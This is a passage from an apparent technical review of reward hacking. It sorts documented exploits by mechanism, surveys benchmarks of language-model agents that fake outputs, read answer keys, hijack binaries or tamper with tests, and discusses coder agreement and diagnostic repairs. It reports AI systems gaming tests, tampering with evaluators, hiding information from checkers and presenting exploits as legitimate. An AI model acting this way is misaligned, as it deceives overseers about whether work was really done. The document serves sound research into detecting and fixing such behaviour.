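| Reward | Jumping tower; jumping pole; empty list; sleeping programs; thick lens; piles of rock (6) | CoastRunners; StarCraft shields; NetHack monsters; Pokémon flowers?; PAIRED?; CycleGAN?; evolved radio?; wedding parties? (8) | 14 | 5 |
| Environment | Twitching swimmers; self-colliding jumpers; vibrating robots; tic-tac-toe; aircraft brake; NERO walls; Q\*bert platforms; alternating food; Q\*bert cliff?; two carbon results? (11) | Box surfing; ramps through walls; Doom fireballs; StarCraft hand-over; running away? (5) | 16 | 4 |
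| Evaluator | Deleted files; playing dead; random performance of tasks (3) | Robot hand; NetHack Oracle; ACES comments; Rainbow Teaming; Minecraft table? (5) | 8 | 1 |
| Termination | Falling creatures (1) | Hip-sliding humanoid? (1) | 2 | 1 |
| All | 21 | 19 | 40 | 11 |

The alternating food comes from an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always presented food and poison in turn, and some networks evolved to ignore the objects and reverse whatever their last reward had been. Shuffling the order fixed the problem, so the fault was in the environment.

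PAIRED is a training method in which one program designs tasks for a learning agent. The program earns reward for the gap between the learner's score and that of a second agent, because a large gap should indicate a task that is difficult but possible. When Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, the program applied stronger forces to the learner and made the task easier for the second agent. This widened the gap, but the training didn't work. The formula rewarded any gap, whatever caused it, but the method also relied on the program treating both agents alike, so the failure could equally be attributed to the environment.

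CycleGAN is a system of neural networks that translates images from one style to another and back. Chu and colleagues trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the photographs from the maps. A map can't show everything in a photograph, so the system hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, which improved its score for recovering the photograph. One could also attribute the failure to another network, which was meant to check that the maps looked real but missed the pattern.

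In the wedding case, a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that a second model rated as positive. The first model steered every story they tested towards a wedding party. Wedding parties are positive, so the main fault seems to be a reward that ignored everything else about a story. But Paul Christiano, whose team ran the training, suggests that the second model measured sentiment poorly and assigned positive ratings to weddings with more confidence than to other happy events. That would make the case an evaluator fault.

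Two more anecdotes in the 2026 paper look similar but don't belong in the table. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that one sentence seemed planted, but it answered the question correctly and exploited nothing. A controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable, as intended, but the way it used the magnetic coils strained the machine as a side effect.

Environment faults lead reward faults by 16 to 14, which is effectively a tie. The Pokémon, PAIRED, radio, Minecraft and humanoid cases could be reclassified as environment faults, and the carbon results and the hide-and-seek agents that ran away as reward faults. CycleGAN and the wedding parties could be counted under the evaluator, and the Q\*bert cliff under termination. Depending on these choices, the reward total could range from nine to 17, the environment total from 12 to 21, and the evaluator total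 from seven to ten, so only termination's last place is secure.

The counts depend heavily on the categories used. Lehman and colleagues classified 13 exploits under misspecified fitness functions, but only six of them count as reward faults here. Of the rest, three are environment faults, three are evaluator faults and one is a termination fault. Their judgement about the most common surprise may still be right in the broad sense they intended, but it doesn't imply that the reward formula is usually the part an engineer needs to fix.

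Environment faults outnumber reward faults 11 to six in the older paper. In the newer one, reward faults lead eight to five, although five of those eight are doubtful. Evaluator faults rise from three of 21 cases to five of 19. Four of those five come from the chapter on foundation models, where language models often supply a reward or judge another system's work. The increase may reflect a real change in how people build systems, but it is based on only a few stories.

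### What a count of stories can't show

Suppose that researchers run $N$ projects, that a fault of kind $k$ produces an exploit in a fraction $p_k$ of them, and that a fraction $r_k$ of those exploits end up in a collection. The expected number of collected cases is

$$n_k = N\,p_k\,r_k$$

The collections reveal only $n_k$. A designer wants to know $p_k$, and nobody knows $N$ or $r_k$. When we compare two kinds of fault, $N$ cancels out, but the chance of being collected does not:

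$$\frac{n_{\text{env}}}{n_{\text{rew}}} = \frac{p_{\text{env}}}{p_{\text{rew}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{env}}}{r_{\text{rew}}}$$

The left side is 16/14, or about 1.14. If an environment exploit is twice as likely as a reward exploit to end up in a collection, then $p_{\text{env}}/p_{\text{rew}}$ is about 0.57. Reward exploits would then be about 1.75 times as common as environment exploits, even though the collection contains fewer of them.

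A case's chance of being recorded probably depends on its mechanism. The stories in both papers were chosen for being surprising or instructive, and Lehman and colleagues write that exploits of unknown bugs surprise people almost by definition and are often entertaining. A robot that walks up a wall makes a better story than one that earns a slightly inflated score by moving inefficiently, so the selection probably favours cases that exploit bugs in the environment.

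Many exploits also go unrecorded. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat them as obstacles, so they fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on. Accounts of surprises fit badly into scientific papers, so most have spread by word of mouth. If bugs are quicker to fix than rewards, researchers may forget more of them, which would instead make bugs underrepresented in the record.

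Evaluator faults can also mislead the person who would report them. The robot hand that hovered in front of an object looked successful to its judges, and if nobody had checked more closely, it would have been recorded as a robot that learned to grasp. The eight evaluator cases are therefore probably a larger undercount than the others, though the collections don't show by how much.

Publicity also affects how many cases are recorded. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an online discussion of Krakovna's list, mentions that the list received new submissions after it attracted attention. The list's growth from 30 examples to around 60 in two years therefore doesn't mean that specification gaming doubled.

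### Language-model agents on tasks known to be hackable

Datasets that keep complete sets of runs avoid some of these problems because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a language model gets a command line and a job, such as configuring a service or training a smaller model, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded.

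The researchers began with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added a prompt telling the model to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks. Further testing confirmed that 331 of them, about 18% of the original tasks, could be hacked. A collection of anecdotes can't provide this rate because it doesn't count the tasks where nobody reported a hack.

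In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made 6,289 attempts between them. Of these, 3,632 were hacks, 1,216 were honest solutions and 1,441 failed. Bercovich and colleagues gave each hack one or more of 11 labels.

| Label | What the model did | Hacks | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passed the tests without any real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Output spoofing | Made up the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
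| Constraint loophole | Met the letter of the instructions but not their intent | 849 | 23% |
| Structural extraction | Read the tests or answer keys | 529 | 15% |
| Binary hijacking | Replaced or changed system tools | 428 | 12% |
| Algorithmic simplification | Used a trivial method that happened to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Mutable input tampering | Changed shared data | 322 | 9% |
| Keyword gaming | Added unused code to satisfy a check | 312 | 9% |
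| Metric spoofing | Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6% |
| Security downgrading | Weakened security while reporting compliance | 80 | 2% |
| Deceptive rationalisation | Presented the exploit as legitimate | 38 | 1% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the labels overlap. There are 6,447 labels on 3,632 hacks, or about 1.8 each.

The most common label, hollow implementation, could fit more than one of the four mechanisms. A hollow implementation could pass because the tests define success too loosely, as with GenProg's empty list, or because they wrongly record a bad result as a good one. Binary hijacking, mutable input tampering and metric spoofing are closer to altering the evaluator. These three labels cover between 428 and 986 hacks, or 12% to 27% of the total, depending on how much they overlap.

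These shares also come from models that were asked to cheat on tasks known to be hackable, so they don't measure how often models cheat unprompted. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. Two thirds of the hacks came from one benchmark, SETA, so the ranking of labels may partly reflect how its designers write tests.

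### Language-model agents without a prompt to cheat

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The instructions were ordinary and didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Every task had an honest solution and some shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

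Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories:

- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps or faking their results.
- **Leakage:** taking answers from information that isn't part of the problem.
- **Tampering:** changing the code or data that produces the score.
- **Proxy gaming:** exploiting weak output checks or measures.
- **Special-casing:** fitting the answer to the visible tests.
- **Denial of evaluation:** disrupting the scoring, for example by crashing it.

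In Thaman's main text, sequence manipulation is the most common mechanism, at 31%, followed by leakage at 24%. A figure caption instead lists tampering second, at 19%, and has it and sequence manipulation together making up more than half of the exploits. The caption probably leaves out leakage by mistake, since 31% and 19% add up to exactly 50%, while 31% and 24% add up to 55%. If all three percentages are right, the other three categories share the remaining 26%.

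The order also depends on how Thaman labels runs that fit several categories. The benchmark records every category a run fits, but the primary label is the one that comes first in a fixed ranking: tampering, denial of evaluation, sequence manipulation, leakage, proxy gaming and special-casing. A run that reads leaked answers and also skips a step is therefore labeled primarily as sequence manipulation. If the published shares count primary labels, as seems likely, they understate leakage and the categories below it.

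Fixed rules assign the labels automatically from logs of what each model did. To check them, Thaman read 50 runs that the rules flagged as exploits and 50 that they did not. The rules were right about 47 of the flagged runs, or 94%. The other three were borderline cases of leakage in which the model listed the files in a folder but never used what it found. If that sample is typical, correcting for such errors lowers leakage to about 19% and raises tampering to about 20%, so it is unclear which of the two is the second most common mechanism.

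Thaman found no missed exploits among the 50 unflagged runs, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial miss rate. If the rules missed an exploit in 3% of unflagged runs, a sample of 50 would still contain no missed exploits about one time in five. That miss rate would raise the average exploit rate under ordinary conditions from the reported 6.5% to about 9%. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

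The mix also varies by model. Sequence manipulation and tampering were the main exploits of o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the two models that exploited most. Several models with exploit rates below 1% mainly used leaked information. The overall shares therefore mostly reflect the heaviest exploiters. The shares also depend on the set-up, since the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% when Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks.

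Neither dataset can show whether evaluator faults are more common than the simulator bugs in the older collections, because every task in these two datasets ends in an automated check and none involves simulated physics. An agent therefore has many opportunities to fool a test but cannot exploit a simulator bug, such as one that lets it gain speed by twitching.

### Why the figures shouldn't be combined

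An average of these three figures would not describe any actual group of systems, because each measures something different. The 16 environment faults were counted among memorable stories. The 62% for hollow implementations is a share of hacks by models that were instructed to hack. The 31% for sequence manipulation is a share of unprompted exploits, most of them by a few models.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and where safety measures fail. They did not calculate a pooled effect, because the studies used different tests, judges and assumptions about attackers. They asked whether several studies had found a problem under comparable conditions, rather than counting how many reported it. They also treated the reward hacking cases reported by METR, an organisation that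 evaluates AI models, as examples under particular conditions and not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

The same reasoning applies within a single dataset. Suppose two coding systems each exploit 5% of their tasks, one by reading leaked answers and the other by changing the tests. A rate that pools both mechanisms makes the systems look identical, but removing the leaked answers would bring the first system's rate close to zero and leave the second's at 5%.

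## Whether the same case is always sorted the same way

Counts of mechanisms are meaningful only if other people would put the same cases in the same categories. Published collections often differ in how they categorize cases, and two papers that share authors put the same robot in different categories.

### Code that does two jobs

The networks that evolved to play Q\*bert found a bug that makes the platforms blink and gives almost unlimited points. Lehman and colleagues list it under unintended debugging, as a fault in the game's software. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna called it reward tampering, her term for cases where a reward function is implemented incorrectly or is embedded in the environment. She used "reward gaming" for cases where the reward is badly designed, as with the CoastRunners score.

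A year later, Krakovna and colleagues treated simulator bugs and reward tampering as separate classes. In their article, tampering means changing the task specification, for example by hijacking the computer that holds the reward. The Q\*bert network didn't change its task specification, so it fits better among the simulator bugs. But the older usage is still in use. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* gives exploiting "reward computation bugs" as an example of reward tampering.

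Both labels are defensible because the reward in these experiments is the game's score. The same program moves the characters and adds up the points, so a bug that awards points is a fault in both the environment and the reward calculation.

William Punch's carbon atom case can also be sorted in two ways. Lehman and colleagues describe the impossible arrangements of atoms as edge cases that the simulator failed to catch, yet they list the case under misspecified fitness functions. The physicists' energy model both simulated the physics and supplied the fitness score, so anyone sorting the case has to decide which of these two jobs it failed at.

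### Deleted and altered answers

The GenProg candidate that deleted its target files also appears under misspecified fitness functions. Lehman and colleagues describe it in the same anecdote as the empty list and the programs that slept forever, two exploits from the same program-repair system that used different faults. The deletion would be reward tampering under Leike and colleagues' definition, because the candidate interfered with the data used to score it.

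A similar exploit occurred in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automated evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. They put this case in their chapter on scientific discovery because FunSearch was working on a mathematical problem. The count of 40 exploits excludes that chapter, and adding this case would raise the evaluator total from eight to nine.

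Another case in the same chapter is harder to classify. The AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs machine learning experiments, had a two-hour limit for running its code. When its experiments took too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, in one run to four hours. The two-hour limit may have been sensible, but the system could edit it. Moving the limit out of the system's reach would have stopped the exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe the target as the evaluation sandbox, which would make this an environment or evaluator fault, although termination seems the obvious category for a time limit.

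### One robot hand, four descriptions

Sources also differ on how to classify the hand that hovered between the camera and an object. Dharna and colleagues file it under flawed rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a learned reward that went wrong because of inaccurate human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists "camera-angle hacks" as a typical environment-level exploit, along with rewritten tests. The fourfold division by the part at fault places it under the evaluator.

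Much of this disagreement is about words, because the survey's "environment" includes the cameras and tests that check a system's work. Someone using the survey's labels and someone using the fourfold division could agree on what happened in a case and still categorize it differently.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts the same kind of case in two ways, and a dispute over words doesn't explain the inconsistency. Its table of levels puts exploits of a verifier, such as an automated test, at the evaluator level. Its later discussion of coding agents puts an agent that hardcodes the expected outputs of unit tests at the environment level, because the agent "learns to optimize the static verifier itself". A reader applying the scheme to a new case of hardcoding would find support for either label.

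### Walking without feet

Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, which raises a different question of whether anything went wrong. Lehman and colleagues put the case under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions".

Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that slid along on its hips. They say its exploit is similar to the six-legged robot's and place it under weak environments. In their closing discussion, they cite both robots and Sims's falling creatures as evidence that reward hacking isn't specific to one kind of algorithm. The six-legged robot's elbow-walking, earlier treated as a valid solution, is therefore treated here as an example of reward hacking.

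The robot behaved the same way in both accounts, so the change must come from a different view of the goal. If the goal was a varied collection of gaits, elbow-walking is a success and might be useful to a robot whose feet had all broken. If the goal was to walk on legs, elbow-walking is cheating. The hip-sliding humanoid is ambiguous in the same way, because it fails the usual benchmark for walking but came from a search for varied gaits.

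It would help if researchers wrote down what they wanted before they ran the experiment. More precise fault categories wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it arises before anyone sorts the case by fault.

### Sorting by the repair

Dharna and colleagues are unusually open about how they placed borderline cases. They say the case of the hiders who ran away across an endless playground could easily have gone in the chapter on flawed rewards, but they put it under weak environments because the researchers fixed the problem by changing both the reward and the environment.

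The case of the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds and let the built-in AI fight for them is even clearer. Dharna and colleagues put it under weak environments because the researchers changed the rules at the boundary. They write that they would have counted the behaviour as hacking the reward function, and moved it to the other chapter, if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control.

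Suppose two teams discover the same StarCraft exploit. One maintains the software that connects the agents to the game, so it changes that interface. The other can't edit the software, so it subtracts points whenever the built-in AI takes over. The agents did the same thing for the same reasons, but sorting cases by their fix labels the first an environment fault and the second a reward fault. The category therefore depends on what the engineers could change, or found convenient to change, as well as on what was wrong.

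A successful fix is still evidence about what caused the exploit. If changing the boundary stops the exploit, the exploit depended on the old boundary, though it may have depended on other things too. When researchers change two things at once, as the hide-and-seek team did with its walls and its penalty, success doesn't show which change was necessary.

Sorting by repair also distorts the counts. If engineers can change a reward in one line but need a week to change a simulator, they will often change the reward, and reward faults will look more common than they are. The count of 40 exploits used the main repair to break ties, so this bias affects some of its doubtful cases.

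This rule can't classify an exploit that nobody repaired. Dharna and colleagues report no repair for the CoastRunners boat, for example, though its reward was clearly flawed. They classify such cases by another rule, which they give at the start of their chapter on environments. The reward was flawed if the agent stayed within the environment's intended mechanics and exploited an imprecise measure, and the environment was weak if the agent pursued a reasonable objective through a gap in those mechanics.

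The two rules can conflict. The StarCraft agents won their battles, which is what they were rewarded for, by leaving the area where they were supposed to fight. Under the second rule, that counts as an environment fault even if the researchers had chosen a penalty. The robot hand case shows the opposite conflict. It is classified under flawed rewards, although the researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth and did not rewrite a reward formula.

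### Why one exploit has several causes

These disagreements arise because an exploit usually depends on several parts of a task in combination. Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent, for example, could only get stuck watching flowers because all three factors that Dharna and colleagues name were present: the novelty reward, the random animation and the raw pixels.

We can write this as a product. Let $R$, $E$ and $O$ stand for the faulty reward, the animated environment and the pixel observations, each with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The exploit $X$ occurs only if

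$$X = R \times E \times O = 1$$

Setting any of the three factors to 0 makes the product 0. The usual test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it, and all three factors pass that test.

| Factor | Change that would stop the flower-watching | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Require a bigger difference before a screen counts as new | May miss small but real discoveries |
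| Environment | Freeze the flowers, water and people | Changes the game that the agent is supposed to learn |
| Observation | Report that flowers are present without showing their pixels | The agent may find another source of novelty |

Whidden made the first change, and it worked, but this doesn't make the reward more of a cause than the other two. The exploit depended on all three together, so we can't say how much of it came from the reward.

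Dharna and colleagues discuss six anecdotes in their chapter on flawed rewards, but their summary connects each one to something besides the objective. They link the CoastRunners boat and the StarCraft shields to features of the environment, the robot hand and the Pokémon agent to how the task encodes observations, and PAIRED and CycleGAN to the actions available to the system. By their account, each case had a second contributing factor, and someone else could reasonably have classified it by that factor instead.

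### Ways to keep the categories useful

A defender of the categories can accept all this and reply that engineers need an informative label that different people can apply in the same way, even if it doesn't identify the one true cause.

One option is to sort each case by the easiest repair that would work, whether or not anyone made it, so that the category doesn't depend on what a particular team did. The Pokémon case would still go under the reward, because Whidden only had to raise a threshold. But which repair is easiest can depend on who is making it. The two imaginary StarCraft teams would still disagree, because only one of them could edit the boundary.

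Sorting by the most general repair gives more consistent results. Sims could have stopped his swimmers from twitching by penalising fast movements, but the faulty physics could still have been exploited under any other reward that free energy could increase. Better physics would protect all those rewards, so the case belongs under the environment. But whoever applies this rule has to guess which exploits a repair would prevent, including some that nobody has seen.

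Someone classifying a case could also ask which part failed to serve its purpose. An aircraft simulator should calculate forces correctly, and Robert Feldt's recorded an enormous force as zero. That is a fault in the simulator on any view, even though a different fitness function might have hidden it. In the Pokémon case, the game animated its flowers as its makers intended, and the screen showed them accurately. Only the reward failed to serve its purpose, which was to encourage exploration. This test gives sensible answers without considering the repair, but it requires agreement on what each part should do. An endless playground is hard to classify this way because nobody had decided how large a playground should be.

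Another option is to allow more than one label per case. *When Requirements Interact* (2026), a paper on coding models, gives each of its 1,044 benchmark requirements one primary category, which keeps the totals simple, and secondary categories for whatever else the requirement involves. The Pokémon case could have reward as its primary label and environment and observation as secondary ones. Two people who disagreed about the primary label might then still list the same three factors.

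Giving a case several labels is useful only if the person classifying it is selective. Every exploit involves some reward and happens in some environment, so someone could attach the reward and environment labels to all 40 cases and learn nothing. A reasonable limit is to list only the parts that a designer could change without changing the task. Freezing the flowers would alter Pokémon Red itself, so under this limit that case would lose its environment label.

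### Measuring agreement

The standard way to test whether any of these rules works is to have two people separately sort the same cases using the same written categories, then compare the results.

Simply counting matches is misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

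In this invented example, two coders sort 20 exploits. Each row shows the first coder's choice and each column the second coder's.

| | Reward | Environment | Evaluator | Termination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Environment | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Evaluator | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Termination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The coders agree on the 14 cases along the diagonal, so $P_o$ is 0.70. Each of them chose reward for 40% of the cases, environment for 30%, evaluator for 20% and termination for 10%. If they had handed out labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen reward $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. Adding the other categories gives

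$$P_e = 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.57$$

The coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 20 cases, this figure is very uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.86, which ranges from poor to very good agreement.

Designers of a taxonomy can also raise kappa by merging categories. If the two coders merge termination into reward, as Lehman and colleagues did with Sims's falling creatures, they agree on 16 cases, chance agreement rises to 0.38, and kappa rises to about 0.68. But the merged category no longer shows which cases need a different scoring window. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) includes this kind of revision in its method for classifying AI agents' errors. Four language models label the same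 records, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again. The revised categories should be easier to apply consistently, but they aren't necessarily useful.

When a category is rare, kappa can be low or undefined even if coders agree on almost every case. Suppose two coders look through 40 exploits for termination faults, and each finds two, but only one is the same. They agree on 38 of the 40 cases, or 95%, but kappa is only 0.47, because two people who almost always answer "no" will mostly agree by chance. In *AVCORP* (2026), two annotators checked language models' reasoning against four criteria, and on two of the criteria neither annotator failed any of the 200 records. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

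### What agreement studies exist

Searches turned up no study in which independent coders sorted the classical cases, such as the CoastRunners boat and Sims's creatures, though one may exist. The published collections use different categories, so their disagreements don't show whether two people using the same categories would sort a case the same way.

The doubtful cases in the count of 40 exploits allow a rough guess at how well two coders would agree. Suppose a second coder used each category about as often as the first and agreed on all 29 cases that seemed clear. If the second coder disagreed on all 11 doubtful cases, kappa would be about 0.59. If they agreed on half of them, it would be about 0.80. Both figures are probably optimistic, since a second coder might well disagree about which cases are clear.

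Most studies of newer systems don't measure whether raters assign the same case to the same mechanism. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two language models judge 1,258 runs. Its kappa measures the judges' agreement on whether reward hacking had occurred, not on the mechanism behind it.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) comes closer. When several AI judges assessed agents' behaviour, they agreed more about which runs were relatively suspicious than about which category each run belonged to. Joint causation would lead us to expect this, since a judge can see that something is wrong without being able to assign it to one part. But the judges were language models, and *Incident-Arena* warns that its comparison doesn't show which judges were more accurate.

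*RH-Detect* (2026) translates labels from eleven public sources into a shared taxonomy. For one source, the translation depends on whether the exploit targets a surface measure or the mechanism that evaluates the work. Using one taxonomy makes the data easier to combine, but it can hide disagreements that the original labels would have shown.

Results from related problems suggest that high agreement is possible under good conditions. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), two annotators with graduate-level training used written guidelines to classify gaps in descriptions of research ideas. For the more detailed categories, their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on real descriptions and 0.85 on synthetic ones. This is the closest comparison because the annotators were classifying faults in specifications. However, they were looking for gaps in a text and didn't have to work out why a system had behaved strangely.

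For *GT-HarmBench* (2026), two members of the research team sorted 30 scenarios into six types of game and agreed on 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.84. The team had generated each scenario to fit one type, so every item had an intended answer. Real exploits have no intended answer, and the Pokémon case could be classified in three ways.

Familiarity with the categories probably helps too. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two annotators developed their categories on 725 records of models' reasoning, then independently labelled another 425. Their kappa was 0.71, which the paper calls "substantial agreement". An engineer using a taxonomy of exploits for the first time has had no such practice.

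A fair test of the classical cases would therefore use coders who had no part in writing the collections. They would need a description of each exploit, a statement of what the designer wanted, and a written rule for cases with several causes. The descriptions should leave out how the exploit was repaired, or the coders could copy the engineers' choice. Even if the coders sorted all 40 exploits and agreed on 70% of them, the confidence interval for kappa would be about 0.4 wide, so a useful answer would need more cases than the two papers provide.

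## From category to repair

Unlike someone sorting published anecdotes, an engineer with a running system can change one part of the task and see whether the exploit still works. Each of the four mechanisms has a test of this kind, and most of the tests need only recorded runs or the trained policy.

### Ruling out ordinary faults

Strange behaviour isn't always gaming. Bista (2026), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning*, lists common faults, each with a symptom and a first question to ask. The last column of the table below adds the closest of the four mechanisms.

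| Fault | Symptom | First question | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Reward rises while the real measure gets worse | Does the reward contain a loophole? | Reward or evaluator |
| Simulator bug | The agent does something impossible | Can a scripted policy reproduce it? | Environment |
| Observation bug | Learning is unstable or fails | Are the observations scaled and aligned correctly? | None |
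| Action bug | The policy sticks at extreme actions or ignores some | Does the log show the action that the system actually carried out? | None |
| Terminal bug | Value errors explode near the end of episodes | Does the algorithm stop counting future reward when an episode is over? | None |
| Evaluation bug | The result disappears with more random seeds | Are there confidence intervals? | None |
| Deployment drift | Trials on live data disagree with training results | Has the data changed? | None |

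Only two of the seven rows describe gaming. The terminal bug is a mistake in the learning code. It is easy to confuse with a loose termination rule, but changing the rule wouldn't fix it. Bista recommends checking the environment first, then comparing the reward with real measures, then checking the code and the evaluation, and tuning the algorithm last.

### Rescoring the behaviour

To test the reward, an engineer scores the recorded behaviour with a measure of the goal that was not used in training, such as finishing position for the CoastRunners boat. A high training score with a low independent score means the reward, the evaluator or the scoring window is faulty. If both scores are high but the behaviour looks absurd, the fault is most likely in the environment. Sims's twitching swimmers did move fast in their simulator, so a second measurement of speed would also have been high.

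Testing sometimes shows that a suspected exploit is a valid solution. Lehman and colleagues describe how Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, which forwards one of several input signals. One solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team assumed it was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation and tested it on every possible case. It passed them all, and it used fewer rules by relying on the order in which the system evaluated them.

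*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a sharper comparison. The engineer takes a recording of the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. In the boat's case, the corrected version might have it leave the lagoon after one lap and finish the race.

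The same comparison works before any training. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

To test the other two, they asked how much risk each reward would accept. If $p$ is the chance of a successful trip, a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

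$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −50. Then $p$ is one third, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost two trips out of three. For the reward to favour driving only if the car crashes at most once in 100,000 trips, a crash would have to be worth about −10 million. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one was for a racing video game.

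These comparisons only reveal faults that somebody thinks to look for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages any undesired behaviour.

### Running it in another simulator

To test the environment, an engineer can run the trained policy with a smaller time step, or in a simulator that someone else wrote. If the policy's advantage mostly disappears, it probably came from the original simulator.

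A policy that doesn't exploit simulator errors may also perform worse in a new simulator, because it has adapted to the one it trained in. The engineer should therefore test such a policy in the new simulator too. If a crawling creature loses 5% of its speed and a twitching one loses 90%, the twitching relied on a flaw in the original physics. It is also better to let each policy react to the new simulator than to replay its recorded actions, because small differences in contact between objects quickly add up.

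Hand-written policies provide another check. Bista recommends trying simple ones before training, including one that does nothing and one that is deliberately bad. If any of them gets an impossible result, the environment is wrong. Hand-written policies can also help diagnose an exploit after it appears. If a scripted twitch can propel a creature through the water, the physics is faulty whatever the reward is.

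### Replacing what the evaluator reads

An engineer can test an evaluator by hiding part of its input. For example, removing the comments from the ACES puzzles does not change what the programs do, so any change in the skill labels must come from the comments.

The engineer can also replace the evaluator. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, did this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a set. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight images of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same initial policy, with the same algorithm and budget, on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it opened the upper drawer instead. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

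| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The first two rows differed only in the evaluator, so the evaluator caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed these failures. Rescoring therefore works best when the engineer counts different kinds of failure separately.

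Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule about averages. Let $p(c)$ be how often an outcome $c$ occurs, $r$ the evaluator's score, and $1/\beta$ how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores. When the push is weak,

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = E[r \mid c] - E[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little, which must have averaged about 0.18. Robometer ranked successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures, but this wasn't enough to keep those failures from increasing.

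An engineer can apply the rule before training. In these experiments, it required between 120 and 512 recorded attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, although they made two of those predictions after training. Someone has to label the bad outcome, so the rule can't predict a failure nobody has thought of.

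After each attempt, their repair returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the images, and has Robometer score the new ones. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if it achieved nothing. A simpler patch, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. On a real robot arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original reward and 8.3% before training.

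A more general repair is to replace the learned judge with a program wherever a program can check the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, contrasts "a verifiable checker you trust" with a model that "you must watch". But engineers need to watch programs too, since GenProg's candidates passed automated tests by returning an empty list and by deleting the target files.

### Changing the clock

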